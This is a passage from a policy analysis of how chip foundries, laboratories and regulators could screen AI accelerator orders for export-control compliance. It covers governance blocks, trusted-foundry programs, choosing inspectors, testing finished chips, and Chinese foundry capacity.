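The customer has a plausible explanation for the override. A factory has to test the multipliers before anyone has loaded a license, so a legitimate chip might need an override too. Whether the override is harmless depends on what controls it. If it is permanently wired to 0, it can never take effect. If an external pin controls it, the risk depends on how the packaging house connects that pin. If the control is a fuse, a tiny element that someone can set electrically after manufacture, the layout shows that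 the fuse exists but not how anyone will set it.

Production tests might not expose the override either. Knechtel and colleagues point out that tests designed to find defects do little to reveal extra functions that a chip rarely uses. A better solution is to put the test override inside the reference block, which could disable it permanently after testing. The foundry could then reject any design with an override outside that block.

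Removing the override would not make this accelerator comply, because the permit signal controls only 20,000 of its 220,000 units. The other 200,000 receive their clock by a separate route, and at 1.5 GHz they reach the TPP threshold of 4,800 on their own. A foundry that follows the block's output would see units that stop correctly, and might not look any further. It has to work back from the multipliers to find the ones that the block doesn't control.

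The customer could also leave every multiplier connected to the permit signal but switch off the licensing block's power. Modern chips often shut down idle regions, and special cells then hold each region's outputs at a fixed value. With the licensing block off, the accelerator runs indefinitely if permit is held at 1 and stops if it is held at 0. The foundry therefore has to check the block's power, clock and reset connections as well as its output.

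### Keys, firmware and settings

A set of masks prints the same circuit on every die. Anything that differs from one chip to the next, such as a secret key for location verification, has to be added later, usually when a factory or packaging house tests the chip. The layout can show that the chip has a place to store the key, but that place may be left empty, or two chips may receive the same key. If they share a key, a chip in an approved data center could answer pings on behalf of a smuggled one.

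A foundry can check information that is the same on every chip if the designer builds it into the circuit. For example, the licensing block uses the authority's public key to verify signatures. If the chip reads that key from fuses, a customer could store a different one and issue its own licenses. If the key is part of the block's wiring, the foundry checks it when comparing the block with the reference. The key can be visible in the layout because public keys are not secret. Designers often store the first instructions a chip runs when it starts in permanent memory whose contents are also visible in the layout, so the foundry can check those the same way.

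Anything built into the chip is difficult to replace. If the authority's private key leaked, anyone who had it could issue licenses for every chip made with the matching public key. The block could contain several public keys, with a way to retire each one, but the layout would not show which keys a particular chip still accepted.

Firmware that the chip loads later presents a similar trade-off. FlexHEGs depend on such firmware because their rules are supposed to change. The foundry can check that the permanent startup code accepts only firmware with a valid signature. But the authority can sign a faulty or outdated version, and a chip may keep running an old version unless it has a counter that blocks old versions. To find out whether the control is active, someone has to test the finished chip after its keys and firmware are in place, and check that it stops when its license runs out.

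## Trusted-foundry programs and the inspection of confidential designs

To find a hidden accelerator or a missing control, inspectors have to analyze a layout that the customer considers secret. The US Defense Department has a related problem when it sends military designs to commercial factories. It has spent more than 20 years working out how to protect those designs, and its methods are probably the closest existing model for putting inspectors inside a foundry.

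### From a government factory to GlobalFoundries

The US government once had its own chip factory, which National Semiconductor ran on secured federal land. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, writes that the factory closed because it had become obsolete and cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial customers. In 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry program, which bought secure production from a commercial company. IBM signed a ten-year contract as the department's only provider of secure foundry services, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

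IBM provided security and agreed to accept small orders, which commercial foundries often delay or turn down. It put several projects on one wafer, which split the cost of a production run among them.

By August 2014 the department had accredited 64 companies for various stages of chip production, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed, according to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the audit agency of the US Congress. Two months later IBM announced that it was giving up its chip factories. It paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them and completed the transfer in July 2015. GlobalFoundries had large investors from the United Arab Emirates, so US officials required a separate board of approved US citizens to oversee the secure work.

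In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing more advanced processes, which left the program without a supplier below 12 nm. The program continues on older nodes. In May 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that its factory in Malta, New York, had received Category 1A accreditation, the program's highest level. That September the company won its third consecutive ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion. Munoz reports in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* that the company received only $17.3 million up front, because the Defense Department pays for chips and services as it orders them. One order from April 2026 is worth up to $26.5 million over a year, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026).

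The program has cost about $100 million a year. Department of Defense budget documents show $129 million for fiscal year 2018, $121 million for 2019 and a request for $93 million for 2020.

### What accreditation examines

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, runs the program and accredits its suppliers, including GlobalFoundries. Glum counted 81 suppliers in 2024, and Chen and Shen reported 83 that September in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*. The suppliers include design companies, mask makers, packaging houses and test laboratories. A custom chip for a specific military use must generally come from accredited suppliers, although the Pentagon can grant waivers.

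Accreditation covers the supplier's people and procedures. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation at a defense-industry conference, lists the main requirements as security clearances for buildings and staff, control over design changes, a documented chain of custody, and internal and external audits. The chain of custody records who held a design file, mask or wafer at each step. If a contractor sends version 7 of a file to the mask maker, the records should show that nobody replaced it with version 8 on the way.

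An auditor can check all of this without knowing whether the chip guides a missile or runs a radio, and the program is meant to keep that function secret. According to the Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* page, trusted sources protect chips from unauthorized reverse engineering and "exposure of functionality". An employee who reconstructed a customer's circuit out of curiosity would violate the program's rules, but a screening program would need someone to do the same work.

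Accreditation doesn't prove that the chips are free of tampering either. In 2023 the Air Force's chief scientist led a panel of 27 experts that reviewed the program at the request of Congress. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the panel's finding that the program protects secrecy but merely assumes that good commercial practice keeps the chips intact. Glum points out that accredited suppliers have had no known cases of malicious parts in more than 15 years, which is encouraging, although a well-hidden malicious part might never be discovered.

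Some military buyers hide a chip's purpose from the foundry. Export rules can prevent a defense contractor from telling a supplier exactly what it needs, and Glum says contractors may respond by ordering through several layers of purchasing companies to hide the end use. A foundry filling in BIS's vetting form could have trouble telling such an order from one placed by a Chinese buyer using shell companies.

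The military's GPS program did something similar by technical means. It wanted a more advanced process than the accredited factories offered, so its engineers removed the military features from the chip design and arranged to add them after manufacture. The State Department then ruled that the chips, as manufactured, were not subject to arms-export controls. This allowed the program to use a commercial foundry legally, but it also shows that a layout may not reveal a chip's final purpose, even when the customer is the US government.

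### Checking production data instead of people

The Defense Department has been looking for a way to use commercial factories that will never be fully accredited. The leading factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and Glum says the accreditation model allowed only companies wholly owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chipmakers also have little reason to adapt to the military's rules. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), leading companies sometimes avoid Defense Department business because the orders are small and the requirements strict.

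The main alternative is "microelectronics quantifiable assurance", in which analysts look for signs of tampering in data that a modern factory already collects. An unexplained delay might have given someone time to interfere with a batch of wafers. If the factory started more wafers than the customer ordered, someone may be making extra copies. The panel thought the approach promising but disliked its name, because analysts can only weigh evidence of assurance, not measure it.

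The department tested the method on three military chips, two made by Intel and one by GlobalFoundries. Design work began in November 2021, and the wafers were finished in May 2023. Nearly all the data reviewers wanted already existed, but companies supplied it in different formats and compiled much of it by hand. The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

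Confidentiality caused more trouble than missing data. Some suppliers of design software required reviewers to sign nondisclosure agreements before seeing the software's output. In the GPS program, the Pentagon was the customer and required contractors to hand over all their design information, and the contractors had strong reasons to cooperate. Licensing restrictions still kept important third-party circuits out of the files, so government laboratories couldn't rebuild the design and verify it independently.

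A foundry inspector would have the complete design, because the final layout includes the outside vendors' circuits that the Pentagon's reviewers were missing. The layout would be harder to read than the design those reviewers had.

Current policy uses both approaches. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets military buyers rely on accredited suppliers, on evidence about the chip and its production, or on other methods that senior officials approve. In August 2026 the NSA and the Pentagon's hardware laboratories published more detailed guidance for custom chips. According to the chip-security company Rambus, programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should do extra checks on any stage those suppliers don't cover. The guidance mainly covers single-die packages, so it doesn't fully address the multi-die packages common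 in AI accelerators.

### Secure Enclave

The government is also paying Intel to provide a secure source of more advanced chips. The Pentagon originally planned to contribute $2.5 billion to the program, called Secure Enclave, and the Commerce Department $1 billion. The Pentagon withdrew in February 2024, and Congress left Commerce to pay the full cost, according to Fortune (2024). On 16 September 2024, Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion.

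Secure Enclave is meant to expand production. An earlier program, RAMP-C, helped defense companies and commercial customers design and test prototypes on Intel's 18A process. Intel (2026) said in July that RAMP-C was complete and that its customers could use Secure Enclave for secure, high-volume manufacturing. Intel did not say in the announcement how many military chips it had made under Secure Enclave.

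A secure Intel factory would give the US military an alternative to TSMC, but it would not help TSMC find out what its own customers are ordering. A buyer trying to evade export controls would be unlikely to choose a factory staffed by Americans with security clearances.

### What a screening program could borrow

The most useful feature of trusted-foundry programs to copy is that they let outsiders work inside a factory. Coleman's panel says the Trusted Foundry program uses independent assessors who work "side by side with the supplier". More recently, the Defense Microelectronics Activity accredited IBM, which no longer owns the factories, to provide embedded security services at another US chipmaker. A foundry could host design inspectors in a similar way, giving them their own room and having them report to someone outside the sales department.

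The inspectors would need different skills. Someone the government has cleared to handle secrets may not be able to find 100,000 multipliers in a layout.

Screening could also use the same rules for handling data. An inspector could view the layout on a computer without an internet connection, in a room where phones are banned, and take out only a short report. According to the panel, protecting classified designs is mostly a matter of data handling and doesn't require a separate production line. Estimates of the cost of adding such protection to a commercial factory run from $200 million to $5 billion. The panel considered none of them credible without further analysis, so they are a poor guide to the cost of design inspection.

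Audit trails would prevent a customer from getting one design approved and ordering another. After approving a layout, the inspector could record its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The mask department would recalculate the hash and refuse any file that didn't match. A log of everyone who opened the file would help find the source of a leak. These records would be useful even if the inspection were fairly simple.

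### Contracts and trade secrets

BIS says only that contracts "could prohibit" foundries from analyzing design files. Foundry contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many prohibit it. A typical confidentiality agreement limits the use of information to a stated purpose. If that purpose is making the customer's chips, checking the layout for manufacturing errors is clearly allowed, but reconstructing the circuit to see what it computes may not be.

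Trade-secret law strengthens these agreements. In the United States, a company that receives a secret under a duty to limit its use can be liable if it uses the secret for another purpose without consent. The law on chip layouts is less of an obstacle to inspection, because the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 allows people to reproduce a layout to analyze it.

US law also protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This might cover a foundry engineer who happened to notice an undeclared accelerator. But the protection is for individuals and doesn't clearly permit a foundry to search every customer's design. For a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, local law matters too.

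In export law, by contrast, BIS's general guidance tells exporters, "Do not self-blind", meaning that they should not cut off information that would normally reach them. A foundry that promises never to look at what its customers' chips do comes close to self-blinding. It could reply that it has never analyzed function in its normal business, so the promise cuts off no information. A regulation requiring inspection would settle the question much better than a lawsuit over an old contract.

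Designers have good reasons for secrecy. The National Academies report that developing an advanced chip can cost up to a billion dollars, and a competitor could learn a lot from seeing the design a year before release. Nvidia and AMD compete with each other but both use TSMC. Samsung and Intel also design chips, so some of their foundry customers are their competitors. A designer may not have the right to approve an inspection of the whole chip, because outside vendors own some of the circuits in it.

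Customers already trust the foundry with the complete layout, so they might also trust it to count the multipliers. Coleman's panel thought that the most advanced factories protect customers' secrets so well that a thief would find almost any other target easier to attack. But inspection would also produce notes, which might explain the main parts of the design in a few pages, whereas a raw layout takes weeks or months to understand. The notes would need at least as much protection as the layout, and the foundry should delete them once the decision is final.

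Approving some designers would reduce the number of designs that need inspection. A foundry would not need to open the latest layouts from Nvidia, AMD or Apple, for example, and would mostly inspect large chips from companies without approval. These companies have secrets too, but many would probably prefer an inspection to being unable to order the chip at all.

A foundry could ask for consent to inspect designs in its standard contract. If only one foundry did so, some honest customers might move to a competitor, and any dishonest ones would. The few foundries able to make advanced chips would therefore have to adopt the clause together, and a government rule is the simplest way to make that happen.

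### The precedent of scanning for licensed circuits

Some foundries already search customers' layouts for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. A vendor that sells a circuit to chip designers may charge a royalty for every chip or wafer sold. To track the circuit, the vendor can put a text label in its layout with the vendor's name, the product and the version. The label doesn't appear on the silicon. When the designer submits the finished layout, the foundry's software reads the labels and reports which circuits the chip contains. The VSI Alliance, an industry group that has since closed, published a standard format for these labels.

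Under this practice, customers already accept a search of their designs when it is narrow, automatic and necessary for someone to get paid, which weakens the argument that they would never accept one. The software can run without determining what the chip does, and the vendor learns only about its own product.

The scan is much weaker as a way to catch cheats, because anyone who can edit the layout can delete a label without changing how the chip works. The scan works because most designers want to keep good relations with their vendors and expect to pay. A buyer hiding an accelerator has no such reason to leave the labels in place.

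Labels could still help with screening and add almost no work. For example, the label on a bought-in interface for high-bandwidth memory may identify it exactly. A foundry that found this label in a chip described as a network controller for cars would have good reason to question the customer. It could also compare the shapes in the layout with those of known vendor blocks. If the shapes matched a memory interface but the label had been removed, its absence would itself be suspicious.

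An inspector would use a label to find a mandatory governance block, then compare the block with the reference design, since a label can be placed over an empty area.

### Choosing an inspector

There are four plausible candidates for the job.

| Inspector | Access | Competence | Incentives | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Already has the layout, but contracts may bar analysis | Knows its own cells and memories; may lack people who can interpret circuits | Loses a sale if it refuses an order, risks a penalty if it accepts a bad one | Few new people see the design, but some foundries also design chips |
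| Government agency | Needs legal authority, and another government's consent abroad | Has expert laboratories but too few staff | Has no sale to lose, but little reason to hurry | Could collect many companies' designs in one place |
| Accredited laboratory | Can work inside the foundry if the law or contracts allow it | Can specialize, but needs testing on known designs | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Its staff may also work for competitors |
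| Pass-or-fail software | Runs on the foundry's own computers | Good at exact comparisons; unproven on full-size accelerators | None of its own, but its operator could give it the wrong file | Low for one run, higher if anyone can run it repeatedly |

**The foundry** would be the cheapest and fastest inspector, but it has an incentive not to look closely. Once it knows that a chip exceeds the export-control thresholds, it may have to apply for a license or give up the order, so its managers may prefer not to know. In the experiment with sellers of shell companies, money weakened the sellers' checks, and one large chip order is worth far more than a shell company. Penalties would help only if the foundry thought the government might later discover a bad order.

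A government agency has no revenue at stake, but it may not have enough experts. Coleman's panel found that the Pentagon's hardware laboratories lacked the resources to support its programs, and that the national security agencies lacked the tools and workforce to deal fully with the most advanced chips. BIS would compete for the same experts. Language models that can analyze circuits should reduce the need for them, but someone would still have to judge the difficult cases.

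Designers outside the United States would have a further reason to object, because an agency that can read a layout to classify a chip can also look for security flaws in it, and the NSA helped create the Trusted Foundry program. The US government also agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of almost 10 percent in Intel, partly in return for Secure Enclave money. A company that orders from TSMC might not want to show its designs to a government that has invested in TSMC's competitor.

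An accredited laboratory could avoid some of these conflicts. Its staff would inspect the layout inside the foundry, so the layout would never leave the building, and would give the government only the result. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that a packaging house can't accurately describe a finished package before it receives the dies, and that it needs technical details from the foundry to do so. A laboratory with access to both companies could combine the die layouts with the package plan, and so might see more than the foundry does.

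Accreditation would have to test whether the laboratory can inspect designs. DMEA's present criteria concentrate on security and process, but the laboratory should also have to classify a set of chips whose performance the examiner already knows. The government should choose the laboratory for each inspection and pay it from a fee charged to all foundries. If the foundry chose, a laboratory that rejected too many orders could expect to lose its contract.

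Software that reports only pass or fail would protect secrets best. It could count transistors, look for memory interfaces and compare a governance block with its reference without showing the design to anyone. Recognizing a disguised accelerator is much harder, and an honest designer who received only a "fail" would not know what to correct.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if someone can ask many questions. Suppose the software reports whether a chip has more than a chosen number of multipliers, and the true number is below 200,000. An employee could find the exact number in 18 questions by asking first about 100,000, then about 50,000 or 150,000, and halving the range each time. The government should therefore fix the thresholds, and the software should run once for each submitted file and keep a record.

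Designers will want a copy of the inspection software so that they can find problems before paying for masks, as they do with a foundry's manufacturing checks. But a dishonest designer could use that copy to change a disguised accelerator little by little until it passes, so the software that looks for disguised accelerators should stay inside the foundry. Exact tests, such as comparing a governance block with its reference, are safe to share because a design can pass only by including the right block.

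A combination would work better than any one of the four. Suppose a foundry receives 500 advanced designs in a year, and 400 come from approved designers or are too small to matter. The software could check the other 100 and pass 85 of them. The laboratory would examine the remaining 15, plus a few picked at random from those that passed, and the government would decide any case the laboratory couldn't settle. These numbers are invented, but with a combination like this, skilled people might have to look at only a small share of the designs.

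The foundry would still control what the inspectors received, so the laboratory should be able to compare the approved files with those in the mask department. TSMC would have to let people who answer partly to the US government into the most valuable factories in Taiwan. Taiwan's government might insist on being the one to accredit the laboratory, and the United States would then have to decide whether to accept the laboratory's results.

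## Checking finished chips, and the factories that screening does not reach

Once a foundry has finished a customer's wafers, the first chips already exist, but there may still be time to stop most of the order from reaching the buyer.

| Check | What it can show | When the answer arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging-house attestation | Total transistors in the planned package | Before the wafers leave the foundry | A later change of plan; what the circuit does |
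| Reconciling quantities | Dies or chips that have gone missing | Weeks or months after shipment | A restricted buyer whose numbers add up |
| Laboratory test | Speed and memory of sample chips | After packaging, before export | Who will use the chips; later changes to settings |
| Teardown | Which foundry made the dies, and how many the product holds | Months or years after delivery | Who ordered the dies; products that analysts can't buy |

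### Dies that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a customer orders an accelerator die of 200 square millimeters on a 7 nm process. If it has the same performance per square millimeter as Huawei's 910B die, its TPP is about 1,530. That is below 1,600, the level at which performance density starts to matter, so the die passes. The result changes when the customer puts several of these dies in one package:

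| Dies in the package | Estimated transistors | TPP | Performance density | In category 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 billion | 1,530 | 7.7 | No |
| 2 | 36 billion | 3,060 | 7.7 | Only if meant for data centers |
| 4 | 72 billion | 6,130 | 7.7 | Yes |

Stacking the dies would not change these figures. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the area of every level counts when a designer stacks logic on logic. The same guidance excludes the area of high-bandwidth memory, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding memory.

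The foundry may see a sign in the layout that a die will work with others, because such dies need a wide connection along at least one edge. But many harmless processors have such connections too. The packaging house has better evidence, since it needs a drawing that shows where every die goes. If the dies come from two foundries, the packaging house may be the only company besides the customer that sees them all.

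If the foundry relies on an approved packaging house's transistor count, it needs the attestation before it ships the wafers, so the packaging house is describing a product it has not yet built. If the customer later orders four dies per package instead of one, the attestation becomes wrong, and someone at the packaging house has to notice that the new drawing contradicts it.

Nobody has to count the transistors if an authorized designer vouches for the chip. Unlike foundries, approved packaging houses have no regular reporting duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it monitors trade data and may require reports from a packaging house that raises concerns.

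A buyer could avoid the package limit by leaving each die in its own package and connecting the packages on a circuit board. Each package would pass on its own, but the links between them would be slower and use more power.

### Comparing wafers with packages

Comparing the number of good dies with the number of packages can reveal an undeclared multi-die product. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 300 dies of 200 square millimeters. If the foundry ships 1,000 wafers and 85 percent of the dies work, the packaging house should have about 255,000 good dies. If it then delivers 60,000 packages, either each package holds about four dies, or each holds one and about 195,000 dies are missing.

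The comparison depends on an accurate yield figure. An error of five percentage points amounts to 15,000 dies, enough for 3,750 four-die accelerators. Losses during packaging, which were reportedly high for Huawei's 910C, add to the uncertainty. A dishonest company could also report working chips as scrap, though an auditor could ask to see the scrap.

Foundries already report to BIS how many chips they sell to authorized designers. If packaging houses reported how many dies they received, used and destroyed, BIS could match the two sets of figures without seeing anyone's design.

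Chip designers that sell finished products can do a similar check further along the supply chain by comparing what they sold with what is in their customers' data centers. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia has become stricter, cutting its list of approved buyers, sending out field inspectors and calling customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

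A suspicious customer may still get chips after a seller cuts it off. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Server makers and distributors also sell Nvidia's chips, so a seller that checks only its own invoices can miss later sales.

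### Laboratory tests under the January 2026 rule

The United States already requires independent tests for some AI chips. Under BIS's January 2026 policy, exporters seeking case-by-case review of a license to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must have every shipment checked by a laboratory.

The exporter declares the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, speed of connection to other chips and peak power use, and explains any change in the specifications since launch. The laboratory then confirms that every figure except peak power use is no higher than declared. BIS must receive the laboratory's certificate before the chips leave the country.

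The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale. It may earn only its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they name a new one. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, which weakens its independence.

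The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there first for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal article, notes that they would presumably face a 25 percent tariff on arrival. That would be $7,500 on a $30,000 chip.

The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. If 10 percent of a large batch break the limits, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the laboratory would need to test about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

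Sampling works well for finding out what a design can do, but less well for checking settings that vary from chip to chip, such as which arithmetic units the factory has disabled.

Measuring TPP is also hard because real programs run below a chip's theoretical peak. The H200's declared TPP is about 15,800. A chip with a true TPP of 21,000 is too powerful for case-by-case review, but if the test program reached only 75 percent of the chip's peak, its measured TPP would be 15,750 and would appear to match the H200's. A competent laboratory would avoid this error by running short tests that keep every arithmetic unit busy and by measuring the clock speed.

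When a chip is new and comes from a small designer, the customer may be the only one who knows how to program it, whereas thousands of programmers know how to get the most out of an H200. A dishonest customer could supply software that leaves half of the chip idle, making it seem slower than it is. To check, the laboratory could measure the chip's power use or ask the foundry how many multipliers the layout contains.

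There is little experience to judge the policy by so far. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS does not appear to have published any test results.

Testing a chip also cannot reveal anything about its buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses, and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Every chip sold to them could pass its test. The January 2026 policy requires exporters to submit information about the buyer's security and remote users, but much of that information comes from the buyer.

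The same approach could work for foundry customers. A new design normally goes through a small first run, so that the designer can look for faults before ordering in volume. A laboratory could test chips from that run while the designer does, and the foundry could wait for the laboratory's result before starting the main order. Honest customers would lose little time. The laboratory could also test any mandatory licensing block.

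### Regular teardowns

The TechInsights teardown of the 910B came roughly two years after the processor first appeared in Huawei's servers. A government could shorten that delay by paying analysts to buy and open every new Chinese accelerator as soon as it goes on sale. The analysts could measure the die and send its dimensions to the foundry without having to work out the circuit. The foundry could then search its orders for that size and compare photographs of the die with the few layouts that matched.

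The search would identify the company that ordered the die, which a teardown alone cannot do, but it might not reveal how the die reached the final product. A state-owned company could also use its accelerators only in its own data centers, and analysts would then need an informant or a stolen sample. Regular teardowns would still make it harder for a foundry to ignore warning signs, because its managers would know that someone would probably open the product later.

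### Matching a modern accelerator with 28 nm chips

The foundry presumption doesn't cover planar 28 nm chips, and TSMC reportedly still makes them for affected Chinese designers if the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015, gives an idea of what a 28 nm accelerator can do. It has 65,536 eight-bit multiply-accumulate units running at 700 MHz, which gives a TPP of about 734. The die is no larger than 331 square millimeters, and Google rates the chip at 75 watts. The table compares it with the H200 and with the B200, a more powerful Nvidia chip:

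| | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 36,000 |
| Power | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| First-generation TPUs needed to match the TPP | 22 | About 49 |
| Power of those TPUs | 1,650 W | About 3,700 W |
| Memory bandwidth of those TPUs | About 750 GB/s | About 1,700 GB/s |

By this estimate, matching a B200 with 28 nm chips takes nearly four times the power. The estimate favors the 28 nm chips, because the TPU handles only low-precision integers, while Nvidia's chips also handle the 16-bit formats common in training. It also leaves out the power needed to connect the 49 chips.

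TSMC's comparisons of its processes give a more pessimistic estimate. It has advertised power savings of about 70 percent from 28 nm to 16 nm, 65 percent from 16 nm to 7 nm and 30 percent from 7 nm to 5 nm, for the same circuit at the same speed. Combined, these savings mean that a circuit uses about 14 times as much power at 28 nm as at 5 nm, so a copy of the B200's circuits at 28 nm would need roughly 14 kilowatts. A sensible designer would use simpler circuits and a slower clock, so the power penalty for a new 28 nm accelerator probably lies between the two estimates.

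Making enough dies would be fairly easy. A wafer holds about 175 dies of the TPU's size, so matching 100,000 B200s would take around 28,000 wafers before losses. SMIC ships far more than that every month across all its processes. Electricity would be a bigger obstacle. The 28 nm replacements would draw between 370 and 1,400 megawatts, compared with 100 megawatts for the B200s.

Some uses would tolerate this. Cameras that recognize faces or license plates need little computing. Overnight work, such as searching an archive of images, can run slowly on many separate chips. Even a language model could be usable. A model with 70 billion eight-bit parameters has to read about 70 gigabytes from memory to write one word fragment, so the 49 TPUs could write at most 24 fragments a second for a single user, compared with 114 for the B200. The TPUs would be much less efficient at serving many users at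 once, because they would have to keep exchanging partial results.

Training the largest models would be affected most. It already uses tens of thousands of accelerators that constantly share results, and replacing each one with dozens of weaker chips would mean many more connections and many more failures. A government with plenty of electricity might accept that for a military project, but a company competing on price would not.

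An ordinary Chinese buyer could legally obtain most of these 28 nm chips without a license, because only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies to them. A TPU enlarged to 800 square millimeters would have a TPP of about 1,770, so a package would need three of them to cross the threshold.

Extending the presumption to 28 nm would therefore catch little. A 28 nm chip has about 15 million transistors per square millimeter, half of TSMC's 16 nm density, so even the largest single die would have only 13 billion transistors, few enough to overcome the presumption. Chinese designers can no longer use the transistor count to overcome it, so the extension would block huge numbers of their ordinary chips for appliances, cars and wireless equipment. A narrower rule could cover only 28 nm packages with HBM or several large dies, which is close to what TSMC is reportedly doing voluntarily.

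### Which foundries matter

Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at 7 nm or below in large volumes. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC have processes in the 16/14 nm class.

TrendForce put TSMC's share of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025 at about 70 percent, Samsung's at 7 percent and SMIC's at 5 percent. Revenue exaggerates TSMC's share of production because advanced wafers are expensive. TrendForce's estimates of capacity, from 2023, divide the market by node and location:

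| Process | Share of foundry capacity in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 16/14 nm and below | Taiwan 68%, United States 12%, South Korea 11%, China 8% |
| 28 nm and above | China 29%, expected to reach 33% by 2027 |

These figures count factories by location, so TSMC's plant in Nanjing counts as Chinese. They still show why screening is more practical for advanced chips. A rule that TSMC, Samsung and Intel followed would cover nearly all advanced production outside China. At 28 nm, many more companies would have to cooperate, and almost a third of the capacity would be in a country that opposes the rule.

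### Output at SMIC and other Chinese foundries

The United States also claims that its rules cover chips made in China with US technology, but Chinese law doesn't require a Chinese foundry to screen customers for the US government, and BIS can't inspect its factories. The United States tries to limit these foundries by restricting the equipment they can buy.

Estimates of their output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C processors in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that new plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would add more.

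Those plans do not show how many chips the factories have actually made. Some of the 2025 processors also contained dies from TSMC. If Huawei made 1.6 million dies in 2026, each with the 910B's estimated TPP of 5,100, their combined computing power would equal about 230,000 B200s. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had already shipped 6 million Blackwell chips. It counts each B200 as two chips, so this is equivalent to about 3 million B200s.

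HBM may limit Huawei more than the number of processor dies does. SemiAnalysis called HBM the bottleneck in 2025. For now, controls on memory and factory equipment probably limit Chinese production more than customer screening by foreign foundries does.

### Whether screening helps Chinese foundries grow

BIS's argument for screening rests on the small number of capable foundries. If a Chinese designer can't use TSMC or Samsung, its remaining choice is a domestic foundry with less advanced equipment, lower output and other customers waiting. The Sophgo case supports this argument, because better checks at TSMC alone could have cut off much of Huawei's supply.

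The opposing argument is that every order a foundry refuses goes to a competitor that doesn't screen. SMIC gains revenue, its engineers gain experience, and Chinese designers stop planning their products around TSMC. The Straits Times notes that TSMC's new restrictions could particularly affect companies developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips, the customers most likely to help a Chinese foundry improve its advanced processes.

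How much a refusal helps SMIC depends on whether SMIC has capacity for the order. If its 7 nm lines are already full, a refused accelerator competes with Huawei's for the same wafers, and China's total output barely changes at first. Over several years, guaranteed demand makes it easier to pay for new factories, although the government would probably pay for many of them anyway.

China's response to the H200 suggests that it would favor domestic chips even if the United States relaxed its controls. Washington began considering licenses in January 2026, but the first chips did not arrive until summer. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved imports case by case and that domestic chips dominated the market by then. Each Chinese buyer was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the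 mainland.

The argument that screening helps Chinese foundries is stronger for ordinary chips. A designer of 16 nm television chips that loses access to TSMC is a good customer for SMIC's 14 nm process, and refusing its order does not help keep accelerators out of China. An exemption for very small chips would reduce this problem. The number of Chinese designers that move such products to domestic foundries over the next year or two should show the effect of the November 2026 rule.
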